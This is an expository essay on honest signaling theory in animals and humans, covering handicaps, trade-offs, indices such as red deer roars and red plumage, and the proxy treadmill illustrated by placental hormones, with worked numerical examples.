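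The formula is also written in terms of claims and responses rather than physical measures such as decibels or centimeters of tail. Számadó and colleagues point out that in Godfray's model, the intensity of begging at equilibrium rises to a maximum and then falls as the chick's condition changes. Chicks in two different conditions could then beg with the same intensity, so the signal would not be honest in the usual sense. Godfray's analysis avoided the problem by leaving out part of the range.

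When fitness is a product, such as survival times mating success, the requirement applies to proportional changes. If a signal slightly stronger than the honest level increases mating success by 1%, it must decrease survival by 1%. Multiplying a male's survival by the same factor at every level of signaling doesn't change his best signal, so the equilibrium cost is again undetermined.

### How much of this is accounting?

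A skeptic could object that D(q) isn't a cost of signaling, because the signaler bears it whatever it claims. That objection has some force. In the example, a signaler with q = 0.4 that claimed to have quality 0 would face a cost of −0.4 + 0.16 = −0.24, so it would receive 0.24. If we set the cost of the lowest claim to zero for every signaler and measure other costs from there, the honest claim costs 0.24.

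An earlier result answers the objection. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, assumed that one baseline signal costs every signaler nothing and that no signal has a negative cost. In their simplest model, signaling any quality up to one's own is free and signaling a higher one is lethal, so everyone signals honestly at no cost. Because real costs are unlikely to jump like that, they also proved that honest signals can cost arbitrarily little under smooth cost functions, provided that the cost starts to rise sharply around the honest signal.

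In Lachmann and colleagues' version of Godfray's begging model, when a chick has received the amount of food its parent would choose to give, one more unit is still worth 0.04 to the chick, after allowing for the loss to its future siblings. They chose a cost of begging that barely rises until the chick approaches its honest request, then rises at 0.04 per unit of food at that point and at nearly 0.08 soon afterward. A chick that asks for less loses food worth more than the begging cost it avoids, and one that asks for more soon incurs a cost of nearly 0.08 per unit for food worth less than 0.04. The total cost of the honest request is below 0.001. They also brought the cost in Grafen's model below 0.01 by letting the exponent in his survival formula depend on quality as well as on the signal.

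These functions are mathematically possible, but they may not be available to an animal. If begging is costly only because it attracts predators, as Godfray assumed, its cost can't bend at a different point for each chick, and honest begging will be costly. Lachmann and colleagues therefore expected low costs where something can make a signal's cost very sensitive to whether the signal is true, but they did not expect signals in nature to be free in general.

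Receivers can sometimes make cheating costly themselves. A male sparrow's black bib indicates how well he fights and costs him little to grow. Rivals can check the claim by starting a fight, and they attack birds whose bibs exaggerate. A peahen can't test a peacock this way, because the quality of the chicks shows only after she has chosen him, so any cost of cheating has to come from his train. Lachmann and colleagues predicted low-cost signals where interests coincide or receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. In their human example, a dealer who says that a car gets 30 miles per gallon when it gets 20 may face a lawsuit, but nobody sues a dealer for saying that it gets 10. The penalty rises steeply only when the dealer exaggerates, so an honest claim can cost little.

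Punishment has weaknesses of its own. If rivals sometimes misread a bib, they will attack honest birds too. Such errors smooth out the sharp bend in the cost function and raise the cost of honest signals. Punishing may also be dangerous or not worth the trouble, and Lachmann and colleagues acknowledged that a complete account would have to explain why receivers keep doing it. But they argued that punishment may last longer than a production cost. Natural selection favors signalers that produce the same signal at a lower cost, while receivers have little reason to make punishment milder.

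Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, predict how much fitness honest signalers will lose when the signal has another use. A swallow's tail, for example, affects its flight. Suppose the best tail length for flying rises by β for each unit of a male's quality. Once females prefer longer tails, every male except the worst grows a tail longer than his best length for flying. In convenient units, an excess of g multiplies a male's fitness by e^(−g²/2), and the excess approaches 1/β among the best males. These males keep about 88% of the fitness they would have without the excess if β is 2, but only about 14% if β is 0.5.

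Imitation is difficult when the best tail length rises steeply with a male's quality. A poor male who copies a much better one has to grow a tail far from his own best length, so the better male needs little exaggeration to stay ahead. When the relationship is shallow, the two have similar best lengths, and the better male has to exaggerate much more before the poor one stops copying him. Signals are honest across this range of slopes, but their cost approaches zero as the slope becomes steeper.

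### Grafen's model as a trade-off

This contradicts only the conclusion Grafen drew from his proof, not the proof itself. His main result is that the marginal cost of advertising must be positive near the signals that males actually send. That also holds in the example above, where honest signals are free. At p = q, claiming slightly more costs 1 per unit, exactly what it gains. The total cost there is zero because the cost is negative for lower claims.

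The total is positive in Grafen's model because the model also assumes that the cost rises with the signal throughout its range and that the worst signalers send the minimal signal at no cost. Számadó and colleagues call these the standard costly signaling assumptions. Both may be realistic, but Grafen's claim that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap" does not follow if either is dropped. Penn and Számadó describe the mistake as a logical one. If waste made signals honest, we would find signals that are both honest and wasteful, but finding some does not show that waste made them honest. They think Grafen's model supports only Zahavi's 1977 suggestion that males adjust their signals to their condition, not the handicap principle.

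The trade-off theorists' own reading of the model starts with its definition of fitness as survival multiplied by mating success. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó and colleagues plot the two against each other, which Grafen never did. The table shows three levels of advertising for a male of quality 0.4, using the same numbers as the earlier discussion of Grafen's example.

| Advertising | Survival | Mating success | Fitness |
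|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (minimum) | 0.160 | 0.008 | 0.00128 |
| 3.69 (honest) | 0.034 | 0.064 | 0.00218 |
| 5.00 (exaggerated) | 0.010 | 0.169 | 0.00173 |

The model treats survival and mating success as benefits and subtracts nothing from either. Fitness is their product, and the honest signal maximizes it. On this reading, the male does not waste survival but trades it for matings until a further trade would lower his fitness. A male of higher quality advertises more because the same increase in advertising takes away a smaller share of his survival. Thomas Getty had made a similar argument in 1998 and 2006, urging biologists to treat sexual signals like any other division of resources between survival and reproduction, and to drop the comparison with sports handicaps.

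Whether "waste" is the wrong word depends on the comparison. Given how females respond, the male in the table does better by advertising at 3.69 than at 2. But if females could see his quality directly, he could advertise at the minimum and still have a mating success of 0.064. His fitness would then be 0.0102, nearly five times as high. He loses the difference only because his quality is hidden. So Grafen's model does contain a large loss, though its size comes from the cost function he chose.

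Számadó and colleagues also reject the milder claim that marginal cost keeps signals honest. "Cost" describes the sign of an effect and "marginal cost" describes a slope, but neither term covers what the signaler gets in return. In a trade-off, one quantity cannot increase without another decreasing. Honesty requires this relation to differ between signalers of different quality, which makes the trade-off condition-dependent. The difference can come from costs or, as in Godfray's model, from benefits. Számadó and colleagues add that these models need marginal benefits as much as marginal costs, so "beneficial signaling" would be an equally good name for them.

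A trade-off can even be between two benefits. Suppose the employer in Spence's game accepts anyone who has spent a year in a training program. The program pays by results, giving an able trainee 11 and a less able one 1, while an ordinary job pays either of them 13 for the year. If acceptance is worth 10, going through the program yields a total of 21 for an able applicant and 11 for a less able one, compared with 13 for either in the ordinary job. Only able applicants therefore enter the program, and they don't have to pay anything to do so.

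Most earlier work on honest signals had neglected deception, but the same idea predicts when it can occur. Under signaling trade-off theory, as Számadó and colleagues call it, signals become unreliable when signalers of different quality face the same trade-off, however costly or elaborate the signals are. An edible butterfly can copy the wing pattern of a toxic one if the pattern is no harder for it to produce than for the toxic one. A male in poor condition who is about to die anyway has little survival left to trade, so he may put everything into one last display that makes him look better than he is.

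### Which disagreements are about words

In the training program, able applicants give up 2 and less able ones would give up 12. Those are the costs in Spence's original game, and an economist would call them opportunity costs. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive* quotes Zachar, one of the trade-off theorists, as asking what it would cost a person to fake a signal "in terms of what else they could have done", which is close to the textbook definition of an opportunity cost. Anyone who already counts costs this way can translate between the two vocabularies without losing anything.

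Defenders of costly signaling theory have largely accepted the proofs that honest signals can have little cost. In a 2014 paper that Számadó and colleagues quote, Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry describe the potential cost of faking as the fundamental aspect of the theory, whether or not honest signalers bear much cost. In 2018 they cited the proofs and reproduced the result in their own model. Fraser (2011), in *Costly signalling theories*, had argued that signals count as costly even if the only cost is the punishment of liars. *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, a study of cooperative fish, likewise uses a definition of costly signaling under which the cost at equilibrium may be zero.

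Chisausky and colleagues (2023) distinguish the handicap hypothesis from the handicap principle. The hypothesis, which they consider sound, is that some signals are honest because they cost worse signalers more, and that honest signalers also bear a substantial cost. They see cost-free and costly signals as two ends of one scale. The principle is that all honest signals work like this, at least where interests conflict and faking is possible, and they agree with Penn and Számadó that it is false. Both camps therefore accept that honest signals can be cost-free, but they disagree about whether "costly signaling" is still a good name for a theory that allows such signals.

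Számadó and colleagues deny that their case is "merely a semantic quibble", and the name "costly signaling" has affected research. Biologists who believed that signals are honest because they are costly spent years measuring how much energy honest signalers use. Such measurements cannot explain why a signal is honest, since any amount is compatible with honesty. They also may not measure a loss of fitness, because using energy on a signal can gain an animal more offspring than it loses. But Lachmann and colleagues gave the same warning in 2001 while still calling their subject costly signaling theory. They recommended altering signals experimentally to see what happens to animals that depart from the equilibrium. The old name may have encouraged the mistake, but biologists could avoid it without renaming the theory.

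One disagreement is substantive. The trade-off theorists say that better signalers get a more favorable "exchange rate", so the same investment increases their fitness more, and Getty wrote that they must be more efficient at turning advertising into fitness. Chisausky and colleagues gave a counterexample with two nestlings. Begging is more costly for the hungry one because it is weak, but it also gains more from food. In their equations, the hungry chick does best by begging at an intensity of about 5.7, with a benefit of 6.4 and a cost of 5.7. The well-fed chick does best at about 2.6, with a benefit of 3.3 and a cost of 0.9. The signal is honest, although the hungry chick gets far less benefit per unit of cost, even when both chicks beg at the same intensity.

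The counterexample refutes the efficiency claim only if efficiency means total benefit divided by total cost, rather than the benefit and cost of increasing the signal. If the hungry chick increases its begging from 2.6 to 5.7, it gains 1.95 at an added cost of 1.82. The well-fed chick would gain only 0.68 from the same increase, at an added cost of 1.01. Honesty depends on this comparison, so the trade-off theorists are right only if "exchange rate" refers to the extra signal rather than the whole signal. *A general signalling theory* appeared after the counterexample but does not draw this distinction.

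The other open question is how large the costs to honest signalers are in nature. Számadó and colleagues expect efficient signals, with little or no cost to honest signalers. Biernaskie and colleagues expect costs to range from almost nothing to a severe handicap, depending on how closely a trait was tied to quality before it became a signal. Both predictions are consistent with the same equilibrium conditions, so to decide between them biologists would have to estimate how the cost of a trait changes with its size in individuals of different quality, which they have rarely done.

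## The view that some signals cannot be faked: indices

In Spence's game, a less able applicant could get the certificate but would end up worse off. Other signals seem impossible for a low-quality signaler to produce. Suppose tigers mark their territories by scratching trees as high up as they can reach. A large tiger can make a high mark with almost no effort, and a small tiger can't match it however hard it tries. Maynard Smith and Harper (1995, 2003) called such a signal an index, meaning that its intensity depends causally on the quality it signals and that signalers cannot fake it.

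The idea is strongest where the quality itself produces the signal, as a tiger's reach determines how high it can scratch. Such a signal cannot be faked, so it needs no cost to keep it honest, however much a signaler would gain by deceiving the receiver. Spence's certificate separates more able from less able workers only while the job is worth less than the certificate costs the less able. If the less able could not get the certificate at all, it would separate the two types whatever the job was worth. An index would therefore make an unusually good proxy, since a receiver could raise the reward for it without making it less reliable.

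Most of the standard examples concern body size. *Wild common crossbills produce redder body feathers when their wings are clipped* lists the huge mandibles of some beetles, the antlers of deer and the frequencies of frog and deer calls. Mandibles and antlers are also weapons, so they contribute to the fighting ability they signal. A model in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability* compared signals that double as weapons with signals that don't help in a fight. Both kinds evolved to exaggerated sizes, but the honest signals were consistently larger because they also served as weapons.

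### The roar of the red deer

Biologists have studied few indices as closely as the roar that a red deer stag gives in the mating season. Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in his larynx vibrate, and the rate of vibration sets the pitch. The sound then travels through the vocal tract, from the larynx to the lips and nostrils, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. The strengthened frequencies are the formants. If we treat the vocal tract as a simple tube, closed at the larynx and open at the lips, the formants are evenly spaced at intervals of

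v / 2L

where v is the speed of sound, about 350 meters per second in warm, moist air, and L is the length of the tube. A tract 50 cm long gives a spacing of 350 Hz, and one 55 cm long gives 318 Hz. Larger animals have longer vocal tracts, so their formants are lower and closer together. According to *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations*, the spacing is among the most reliable acoustic predictors of an animal's size, even among animals of the same sex and age. Pitch can be much less informative. Among people of the same sex, it is a poor guide to height.

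*Roaring High and Low*, a study of Iberian stags, describes earlier experiments that played recorded roars to Scottish red deer during the mating season. Females preferred roars with lower formants, which indicate a larger male, and rival males also responded to the formants.

But the anatomy of the stag's throat complicates the case, because it lets stags sound larger than they are. A permanently low larynx makes the vocal tract longer, and biologists long believed that only humans had one, as an adaptation for speech. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* recounts how Fitch and David Reby discovered in 2001 that some deer have one too. Others have since found the same anatomy in several gazelles and all of the big cats. Red deer stags can also pull the larynx further down toward the breastbone as they roar. *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body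 size* describes the result as formant spacing abnormally low for the animal's true size.

Even so, the formant spacing at full extension is an honest indicator of body size in Scottish red deer. Suppose, for example, that a smaller and a larger stag can each lengthen the vocal tract by 40%.

| | Larynx at rest | Larynx fully lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller stag | 50 cm, 350 Hz | 70 cm, 250 Hz |
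| Larger stag | 55 cm, 318 Hz | 77 cm, 227 Hz |

If a smaller stag could lower his larynx and his larger rival could not, the smaller stag's formants would be closer together, and listeners would rank the two wrongly. The ability should spread, since stags without it sound small. Once every stag lowers his larynx as far as his anatomy allows, the larger stag again has the lower formants. Lowering the larynx then gives no stag an advantage, but one who stopped doing it would be at a disadvantage. Listeners can rank stags correctly as long as they compare them with one another or have adjusted to the new range.

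The earlier stages of this history are inferred from living animals, and not from deer alone. Koalas also have a lowered larynx, and *Do Red Deer Stags Use Roar Fundamental Frequency to Assess Rivals?* lists them with red deer as the species in which experiments have shown that receivers use the information in male calls. If the low larynx evolved for exaggeration in these animals, signalers have shifted the constraint more than once, and in red deer the constraint now holds at a new limit.

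Two links connect a stag's roar to his size. The first is physical, because the length of his vocal tract determines the spacing of the formants, and no stag can evolve a way around that. The second is anatomical, because larger stags have longer vocal tracts, but evolution can change this relationship and apparently has. The roar is therefore a reliable indicator of the vocal tract's length at that moment, but receivers want to know the stag's size, and for that they depend on the limits his anatomy places on the length of the tract.

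Receivers might also notice the exaggeration as it happens. In a typical roar, the larynx starts a little below its resting position and reaches its lowest point toward the middle, so the formants fall during the call. In the most intense roars, stags pull the larynx down before they begin. *Static and dynamic formant scaling conveys body size and aggression* suggests that a roar with a constantly low larynx may sound more intimidating, and predicts that selection should remove audible changes in vocal tract length from aggressive calls. Nobody has tested this prediction widely in animals.

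### Red feathers as a report on the cells

The second well-known case is the red and yellow coloring that many birds and fish get from pigments called carotenoids. Vertebrates cannot make carotenoids and must get them from food. Many birds eat yellow carotenoids and convert them to red ones by adding oxygen. In *Carotenoid ornaments and the spandrels of physiology*, Hill, Weaver and Powers argue that the color is an index because its production depends on the same cellular processes that keep the bird alive. On this view, a male whose cells work badly could not turn fully red, however much he gave up to do so. *Cellular respiration the nexus of stress, condition, and ornamentation* calls such ornaments "uncheatable signals" of how efficiently cells extract energy from food.

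The main rival explanation is a trade-off in which carotenoids are scarce and the immune system also needs them, so a sick male has fewer to spare for his feathers. Many researchers tested this by giving birds an infection or a toxin and watching the color fade. Hill and colleagues point out that illness could also fade the color by disrupting how the body absorbs or processes the pigment, so the result fits either explanation.

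Experiments on canaries avoided the problem by using mutations. Ordinary yellow canaries absorb carotenoids and put them in their feathers. One mutation stops the birds from absorbing carotenoids, and another lets them absorb the pigments but keeps them out of the feathers, which grow white. If coloring the feathers used up something the body needed, the white birds with carotenoids in their blood should have been healthier than the yellow ones. The researchers found no effect on immune function or oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells. This is good evidence against a trade-off over the pigment itself, at least in canaries. It doesn't show that the color is an index, because a trade-off could involve something else and the boldest claims concern red pigments, not yellow ones.

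Evidence on the red pigments is mixed. In *Carotenoid-based coloration predicts both longevity and lifetime fecundity in male birds*, redder partridges lived longer and had higher lifetime fecundity, though testosterone weakened the connection. *Opposing effects of oxidative challenge and carotenoids on antioxidant status* reports that a chemical that causes oxidative stress made zebra finches less colorful. According to the paper, failing mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy, are a doubtful explanation because these finches probably make their red pigment elsewhere in the cell. Wild southern red bishops fit the index claim worst. *Seasonal but not sex-biased gene expression of the carotenoid ketolase, CYP2J19* found that the redness of their feathers was unrelated to the activity of the gene that converts yellow pigment to red, and that body condition predicted neither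 redness nor gene activity. Color can evidently carry information about health in some birds, but it is unsettled whether the machinery of the cell forces it to do so.

### Other ways to look red

Even if a bird's cells did limit how much red pigment it could make, a female would see only the color. Fish and lizards can produce similar colors with pteridines, pigments they make themselves. Grether, Hudon and Endler (2001), in *Carotenoid scarcity, synthetic pteridine pigments and the evolution of sexual coloration*, studied guppies, whose orange spots contain both pteridines and carotenoids. Guppies get carotenoids from food, so where carotenoids are scarce, a brightly colored male should be good at finding food, unless he can make up the shortage with pteridines.

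*Countergradient variation in the sexual coloration of guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (Grether, Cummings and Hudon, 2005) reports that male guppies in Trinidad make more of their own pigment in streams where they get more carotenoids, which keeps the two pigments in a roughly constant ratio. Grether had expected the opposite. In *They call it 'guppy love'* (2011), he explains that this ratio maintains the hue that females prefer. Guppies therefore don't use the pigment they make to hide a shortage of carotenoids, at least when whole streams are compared, though one can tell little about a male's diet from the hue of his spots. Agamid lizards come closer to faking, because the pigments they make do compensate for scarce carotenoids, according to *Pteridine pigments compensate for environmental availability of carotenoids* (Stuart-Fox, Rankin and colleagues). *Carotenoid-based coloration in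 cichlid fishes* reports that such pigments contribute little to the color of the few cichlids that biologists have examined.

Birds have another method, which needs no extra pigment. McCoy, Shultz and colleagues (2023), in *The carotenoid redshift*, explain it with the formula for the share of light that a thick layer of feathers reflects:

R = e^(−ad)

Here a depends on the concentration of the pigment and d is the distance that light travels through it. If a feather reflects 60% of red light and 20% of blue light, doubling the pigment squares both fractions, giving 36% and 4%. The feather is darker but also redder, because it now reflects nine times as much red light as blue instead of three times as much. Doubling the distance has the same effect, because only the product ad appears in the formula. A female therefore can't tell from the color whether the male has more pigment or feathers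 in which light travels farther.

Male tanagers appear to have such feathers. McCoy, Shultz and colleagues (2021), in *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers*, compared museum specimens of one male and one female from each of ten kinds of tanager. The males' colors were significantly more saturated, although the females had an estimated 95% as much pigment. The difference seemed to come mainly from feather shape. The branches of a typical male feather were about 40 by 28 micrometers in cross-section, compared with 22 by 19 in females, and simulations showed more light passing through the male shape. The study was exploratory, with only 20 birds and an indirect measure of pigment. *Hidden white and black feather layers enhance plumage coloration in tanagers* has since described another structure that enhances color in related birds, a concealed layer of white or black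 under the colored feathers.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that less fit males might use feather structure to look healthier than they are, but a difference in structure between males and females does not establish that. If all males of a species have similar feathers, the structure makes them all redder, and the male with the most pigment is still the reddest, just as the largest stag still has the lowest formants. Structure would mislead females only if it varied among males independently of their health. Some evidence suggests that it does. One study found no apparent correlation between feather microstructure and condition, and another found that pigment content explained only 32% to 51% of the variation in color. But McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that too little is known about how the structures develop to call them honest or dishonest.

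### What keeps the constraint in place

Számadó and colleagues object that a constraint does not fully explain honesty. If stags can't fake a deeper roar today, we still need to know how that limit evolved and why no stag has evolved a way around it. They also consider the standard examples untested, because an animal that cannot cheat looks just like one that would lose more than it gained by cheating. For example, a small stag might be able to grow a longer vocal tract, but only by giving up something he needs more. The roar would then be honest because of a condition-dependent trade-off, and calling it an index would describe only the mechanism.

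Hill and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation for such constraints. They argue that selection for working cells linked color to health before any female paid attention to color, and that females then evolved a preference for a trait that was already informative. They therefore predict that some traits will reflect condition even in species where mates can't see them, and that a new trait can do so as soon as it appears. They cite evidence for both predictions, along with an experiment in which sexual selection did not make traits more dependent on condition. Their account explains how the link could arise, but not why it lasts once females prefer redder males and any male that could become redder without being healthier would gain.

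Biernaskie and colleagues addressed that part of the problem in 2014 by adding a growth mechanism to a costly signaling model. They concluded that natural selection favors causal links between quality and signal because the links spare signalers the cost of dishonesty. The earlier signaler that received q − (p − q)² for claiming quality p illustrates this in simplified form. Suppose half the males have quality 0.4, half have quality 0.8, and receivers believe all claims. A gene that makes every carrier claim 0.6 reduces each one's payoff by 0.04, because the poor males exaggerate and the good ones understate. A gene that makes the signal grow in response to a hormone whose level rises with quality could give each male the right signal and avoid the loss. The second gene should spread, and an individual male would then be unable to grow a false signal.

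On this account, the index and the cost of cheating are parts of the same explanation. The signal's link to the hormone keeps it honest, and selection preserves that link because cheating is costly. An index of this kind is therefore reliable only while cheating remains costly. If exaggeration increased a male's fitness, selection would favor males whose signals did not depend on the hormone. The height of a tiger's scratch marks does not need this protection, because even a gene that made a tiger grow larger could not let it scratch higher than it can reach.

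Their 2018 model of swallows' tails also predicts that when the reward for a signal grows, the signal remains honest but males give up more fitness to produce it. In the earlier example with β = 2, doubling the strength of the females' preference doubles the excess length among the best males, who then keep about 61% of their fitness instead of 88%. In barn swallows, this exaggeration may add little information. Biernaskie and colleagues cite research suggesting that the tail length best for flight would by itself give females almost all the information they need about a male's quality.

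### Unable to cheat, or unlikely to succeed

Some philosophers of science reject the distinction between indices and fakeable signals as an artifact of popular signaling models. A modeler has to decide at the outset which signals each type of signaler can send. The strong signal is an index if low-quality signalers cannot send it, and fakeable if they can send it at a cost. Real signalers often fall between these two cases, because they could fake a signal but would find it difficult or would usually fail. Once a model allows for this, cost is only one of several factors that prevent deception, and probably not the most important.

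Spence's game can also model the cases in between. Suppose a less able applicant can try once for the certificate, at cost c and with probability s of success. With a job worth 10, trying is worthwhile only if 10s > c. The original certificate had s = 1 and c = 12, while a perfect index has s = 0. But a cost of 4 would also deter an applicant with a 30% chance of success, since the attempt is worth only 3 on average. And if attempts are free but succeed just 5% of the time, every less able applicant will try, but few will get the certificate. With one able applicant in three, about 91% of certificate holders are able, so the certificate is highly informative even though it is free and can be faked.

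This argument seems right that there is no sharp boundary, but signals that are hard to fake still behave differently from signals that are expensive to fake. If the job is worth 15, the attempt that costs 4 becomes worthwhile, because it now brings in 4.5 on average. The free attempt still has only a 5% chance of success, so the certificate remains just as informative. A larger reward would make it less informative only if it led applicants to improve their chances, for instance by paying for better forgeries. The lowered larynx suggests that signalers can sometimes do the equivalent, given enough generations. Some theorists therefore see indices as merely the signals that take longest to fake. The same doubt applies to any mechanical check on an AI's work that developers hope to use as an index.

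Experiments could show how firmly a particular constraint holds. Hill and colleagues recommend genetic manipulation, including putting the machinery for making ornamental pigments into cells in a laboratory. If researchers could get a cell to produce plenty of red pigment while its energy supply was failing, redness could in principle be faked, even if no bird had yet evolved a way to do it.

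## The view that every rewarded signal is eventually faked

The equilibria in Spence's and Grafen's models assume that signalers choose from a fixed set of signals whose costs don't change. But signalers gain by finding less costly ways to produce a rewarded signal, so they are under constant pressure to find them. McCoy and Haig (2020), in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, conclude that honest signaling is not an equilibrium and expect the proxy treadmill instead.

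### How the treadmill works

McCoy and Haig start with school exams. After Texas attached high stakes to test scores, scores soared, but skills such as reading did not improve. They argue that mate choice is also a high-stakes test, and give the example of a bird whose females judge males by how red their feathers are.

Suppose females accept any male with a redness of at least 100. Some males then evolve a feather structure that makes them 25% redder, like the structures McCoy and colleagues described in tanagers. A male whose pigment alone would give him a redness of 80 now reaches 100 and is accepted. Females can exclude him again by raising the minimum to 125. But the higher minimum also excludes a male with a redness of 110 who lacks the structure, so males like him now need it too, and the structure spreads faster. Once every male has it, females choose the same males as before from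 a redder population.

Females can also add a second test, such as the vigor of a male's dance. McCoy and Haig argue that even if color no longer indicates health, a female who ignores it while others still care about it risks having sons that few females will accept. If nine females in ten still insist on red feathers, a drab son will be acceptable to only one in ten, however healthy he is. The old preference therefore survives as what they call "aesthetic residue", and males have to be red and dance well. McCoy and Haig compare this to Princeton University, which introduced a policy against grade inflation in 2004 and dropped it in 2014 because no comparable university had followed and low grades could hurt its students in the job market.

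This last step depends on other receivers judging the first receiver's offspring or students. An employer who stops reading cover letters faces no such penalty, and employers on Freelancer.com turned to work histories when letters became less informative. Receivers who are free to switch should replace signals that become less informative instead of accumulating them.

Comparing the long-tailed dance fly, *Rhamphomyia longicauda*, with a related species comes close to showing a signal before and after it was faked. Male long-tailed dance flies bring females food in exchange for mating and prefer females with swollen abdomens. In the related species, a swollen abdomen indicates developed eggs. But female long-tailed dance flies swallow air just before the display and inflate pouches on the abdomen, which hides how developed their eggs are.

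Even a signal that resembles the tiger's scratch mark can be exaggerated. Dwarf mongooses typically do a handstand to leave scent marks on objects, and other mongooses spend longer investigating higher marks. Undersized males mark higher than expected for their size. Reach still limits how high a mongoose can mark, but a handstand extends its reach. If every mongoose did the same handstand, height would again indicate size, much as a red deer's roar does now that every stag lowers his larynx.

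McCoy and Haig accept that many displays correlate with quality. They suggest that indices may resist faking, as may displays that combine song, drumming and movement, and they list which signals resist it best as an open question. So their paper supports a weaker claim than that every signal is eventually faked. Its animal examples are cases where biologists have already found deception, and it leaves open how common deception is in wild populations. McCoy and Haig suggest that much deception goes unnoticed because selection favors deception that is hard to detect. That is plausible, but it also means that finding few cheats would not count against the view that every signal is eventually faked.

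### The hormone that keeps a pregnancy going

McCoy and Haig's most detailed case is human pregnancy, where the genes behind the signal are better known than those behind most mating displays. At least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception. McCoy and Haig see this partly as a test of the embryo's quality, which neither mother nor embryo has to be aware of. A mother whose body ends a weak pregnancy early can put her resources into a stronger one, while each embryo gains by passing, whatever its quality.

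After ovulation, the ruptured follicle in the ovary becomes the corpus luteum, a temporary gland that makes progesterone, which maintains the lining of the uterus. In most mammals, the mother's pituitary gland keeps the corpus luteum working by releasing luteinizing hormone (LH). If LH is too low, progesterone falls and the mother sheds the lining, along with any embryo attached to it. This gives the mother's body control over whether the pregnancy continues.

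In the ancestors of monkeys and apes, a gene for part of the LH molecule was duplicated, and a copy became active in the placenta. Keegan and Patten (2022), in *Selfish evolution of placental hormones*, date the duplication to between 35 and 55 million years ago. The placental version, chorionic gonadotropin (CG), binds to the same receptor as LH. According to *Evolution of Placental Hormones*, lemurs, lorises and tarsiers don't have CG, while horses and their relatives evolved it independently. An embryo that released CG could keep the corpus luteum working even if the mother's LH ran out. McCoy and Haig compare this to a student forging an A+ on a report card.

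In their account, mothers then evolved to require more of the hormone. The amount needed to sustain the corpus luteum rises rapidly after ovulation in species whose embryos make CG, but not in other mammals. An embryo therefore has to produce a large amount of CG to survive. To make CG, an embryo must build a protein and attach sugars to it, so the once-forged signal became honest because a high output showed that the embryo's basic machinery worked.

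Embryos later evolved two ways to raise the level of CG without being any healthier. The first was extra copies of the gene. A single set of human chromosomes now has six copies and a rhesus macaque's has three, although *Evolution of Placental Hormones* reports that many such copies in monkeys and apes are inactive in the placenta. The second was a change that keeps the hormone in the blood longer. *LHCGR phamacodynamic effects during follicular maturation* describes how the gene lost its original stop codon, the point where a cell stops building the protein. As a result, the protein has a tail of about 30 extra amino acids, and the sugars attached to this tail slow the hormone's removal.

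If an embryo produces the hormone at a steady rate r and its half-life in the blood is h, the concentration settles at

c = r · h / ln 2

Doubling either the production rate r or the half-life h doubles the hormone's concentration. LH has a half-life of 21 to 25 minutes, while estimates for human CG range from 11 to 462 hours, and *Genomics and genetics of gonadotropin beta-subunit genes* gives a typical value of about 24 hours. At the same production rate, increasing the half-life from 24 minutes to 24 hours multiplies the concentration by 60. The first embryos with the longer-lived hormone would have had a large advantage over equally healthy rivals. McCoy and Haig argue that mothers became less responsive as a result, and that embryos now have to produce "heroic concentrations" to avoid miscarriage.

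Keegan and Patten offer another explanation, in which no one is testing anything. Suppose that one version of a chromosome carries a gene that weakens the mother's LH next to a gene that strengthens the placenta's CG. A mother with one copy passes it to half of her embryos. Those that inherit it make enough CG to survive, while the others are more likely to miscarry unless they get a copy from their father. Let t be the proportion of embryos without the version that die because of it, and s the proportion by which it reduces the mother's number of children. A rare version spreads if

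t > 2s

If all the embryos without it die, t is 1, and the version spreads even if the mother has only slightly more than half as many surviving children, because all of them carry it instead of half. Keegan and Patten call this gestational drive. It can make mothers rely more and more on the embryo's hormone without benefiting either.

The two explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions about genes. Drive works only if the two genes are close together on a chromosome, as the LH and CG genes are. A change in the hormone's receptor, whose gene is on a different chromosome, could also make a mother less responsive. Such a change would fit McCoy and Haig's account, but drive could not explain it. CG also has other functions, including effects on immune cells in the uterus, so its high level may not be entirely a response to a test.

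The comparison between species is good evidence that the signal escalated, but weaker evidence that CG stopped indicating an embryo's health. All human embryos now inherit the long-lived hormone, and a healthy embryo may still produce more of it than an unhealthy one. If so, the long-lived form misled mothers only while it was spreading.

### Three rates of change

McCoy also co-wrote John and colleagues' paper on proxy failure, which adopted the idea of the treadmill. In a commentary on that paper, *The determinants of proxy treadmilling in evolutionary models of reliable signals*, Harris (2024) asked why honesty is stable in models such as Grafen's when McCoy and Haig expect a treadmill. The reason is that Grafen's model holds the cost of advertising fixed, while John and colleagues count lowering that cost as one more way of improving the proxy.

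The commentary builds on *The role of signaling constraints in defining optimal marginal costs* (Harris, Daon and Nanjundiah, 2020), which simulates a population of individuals choosing mates. In that model, limits on producing and perceiving signals affect which marginal costs keep a signal informative, even though these limits are unrelated to quality. Harris adds the possibility that the marginal cost itself declines. The commentary therefore follows the receivers' preference for the signal (p), the signalers' investment in it (s) and its marginal cost (m), and writes Δp, Δs and Δm for their rates of change.

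| Relation between the rates | Expected outcome |
|---|---|
| Preference changes much faster than the signal, and marginal cost hardly changes (Δp ≫ Δs ≫ Δm) | Costly signals can be stable, and receivers abandon any that inflate |
| Marginal cost falls faster than the signal grows (Δm > Δs) | Cost no longer restrains the signal, so even costly signals inflate unless something else keeps Δs low |
| Preference changes slowly compared with the signal (low Δp) | Inflated signals last longer, and receivers replace them less often |

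The first row describes the handicap models and the second describes the treadmill. Zahavi allowed for both. Zahavi and Zahavi (1997) suggested that signals can inflate as they become less costly and that other signals then replace them, but Harris points out that no one has modeled this process.

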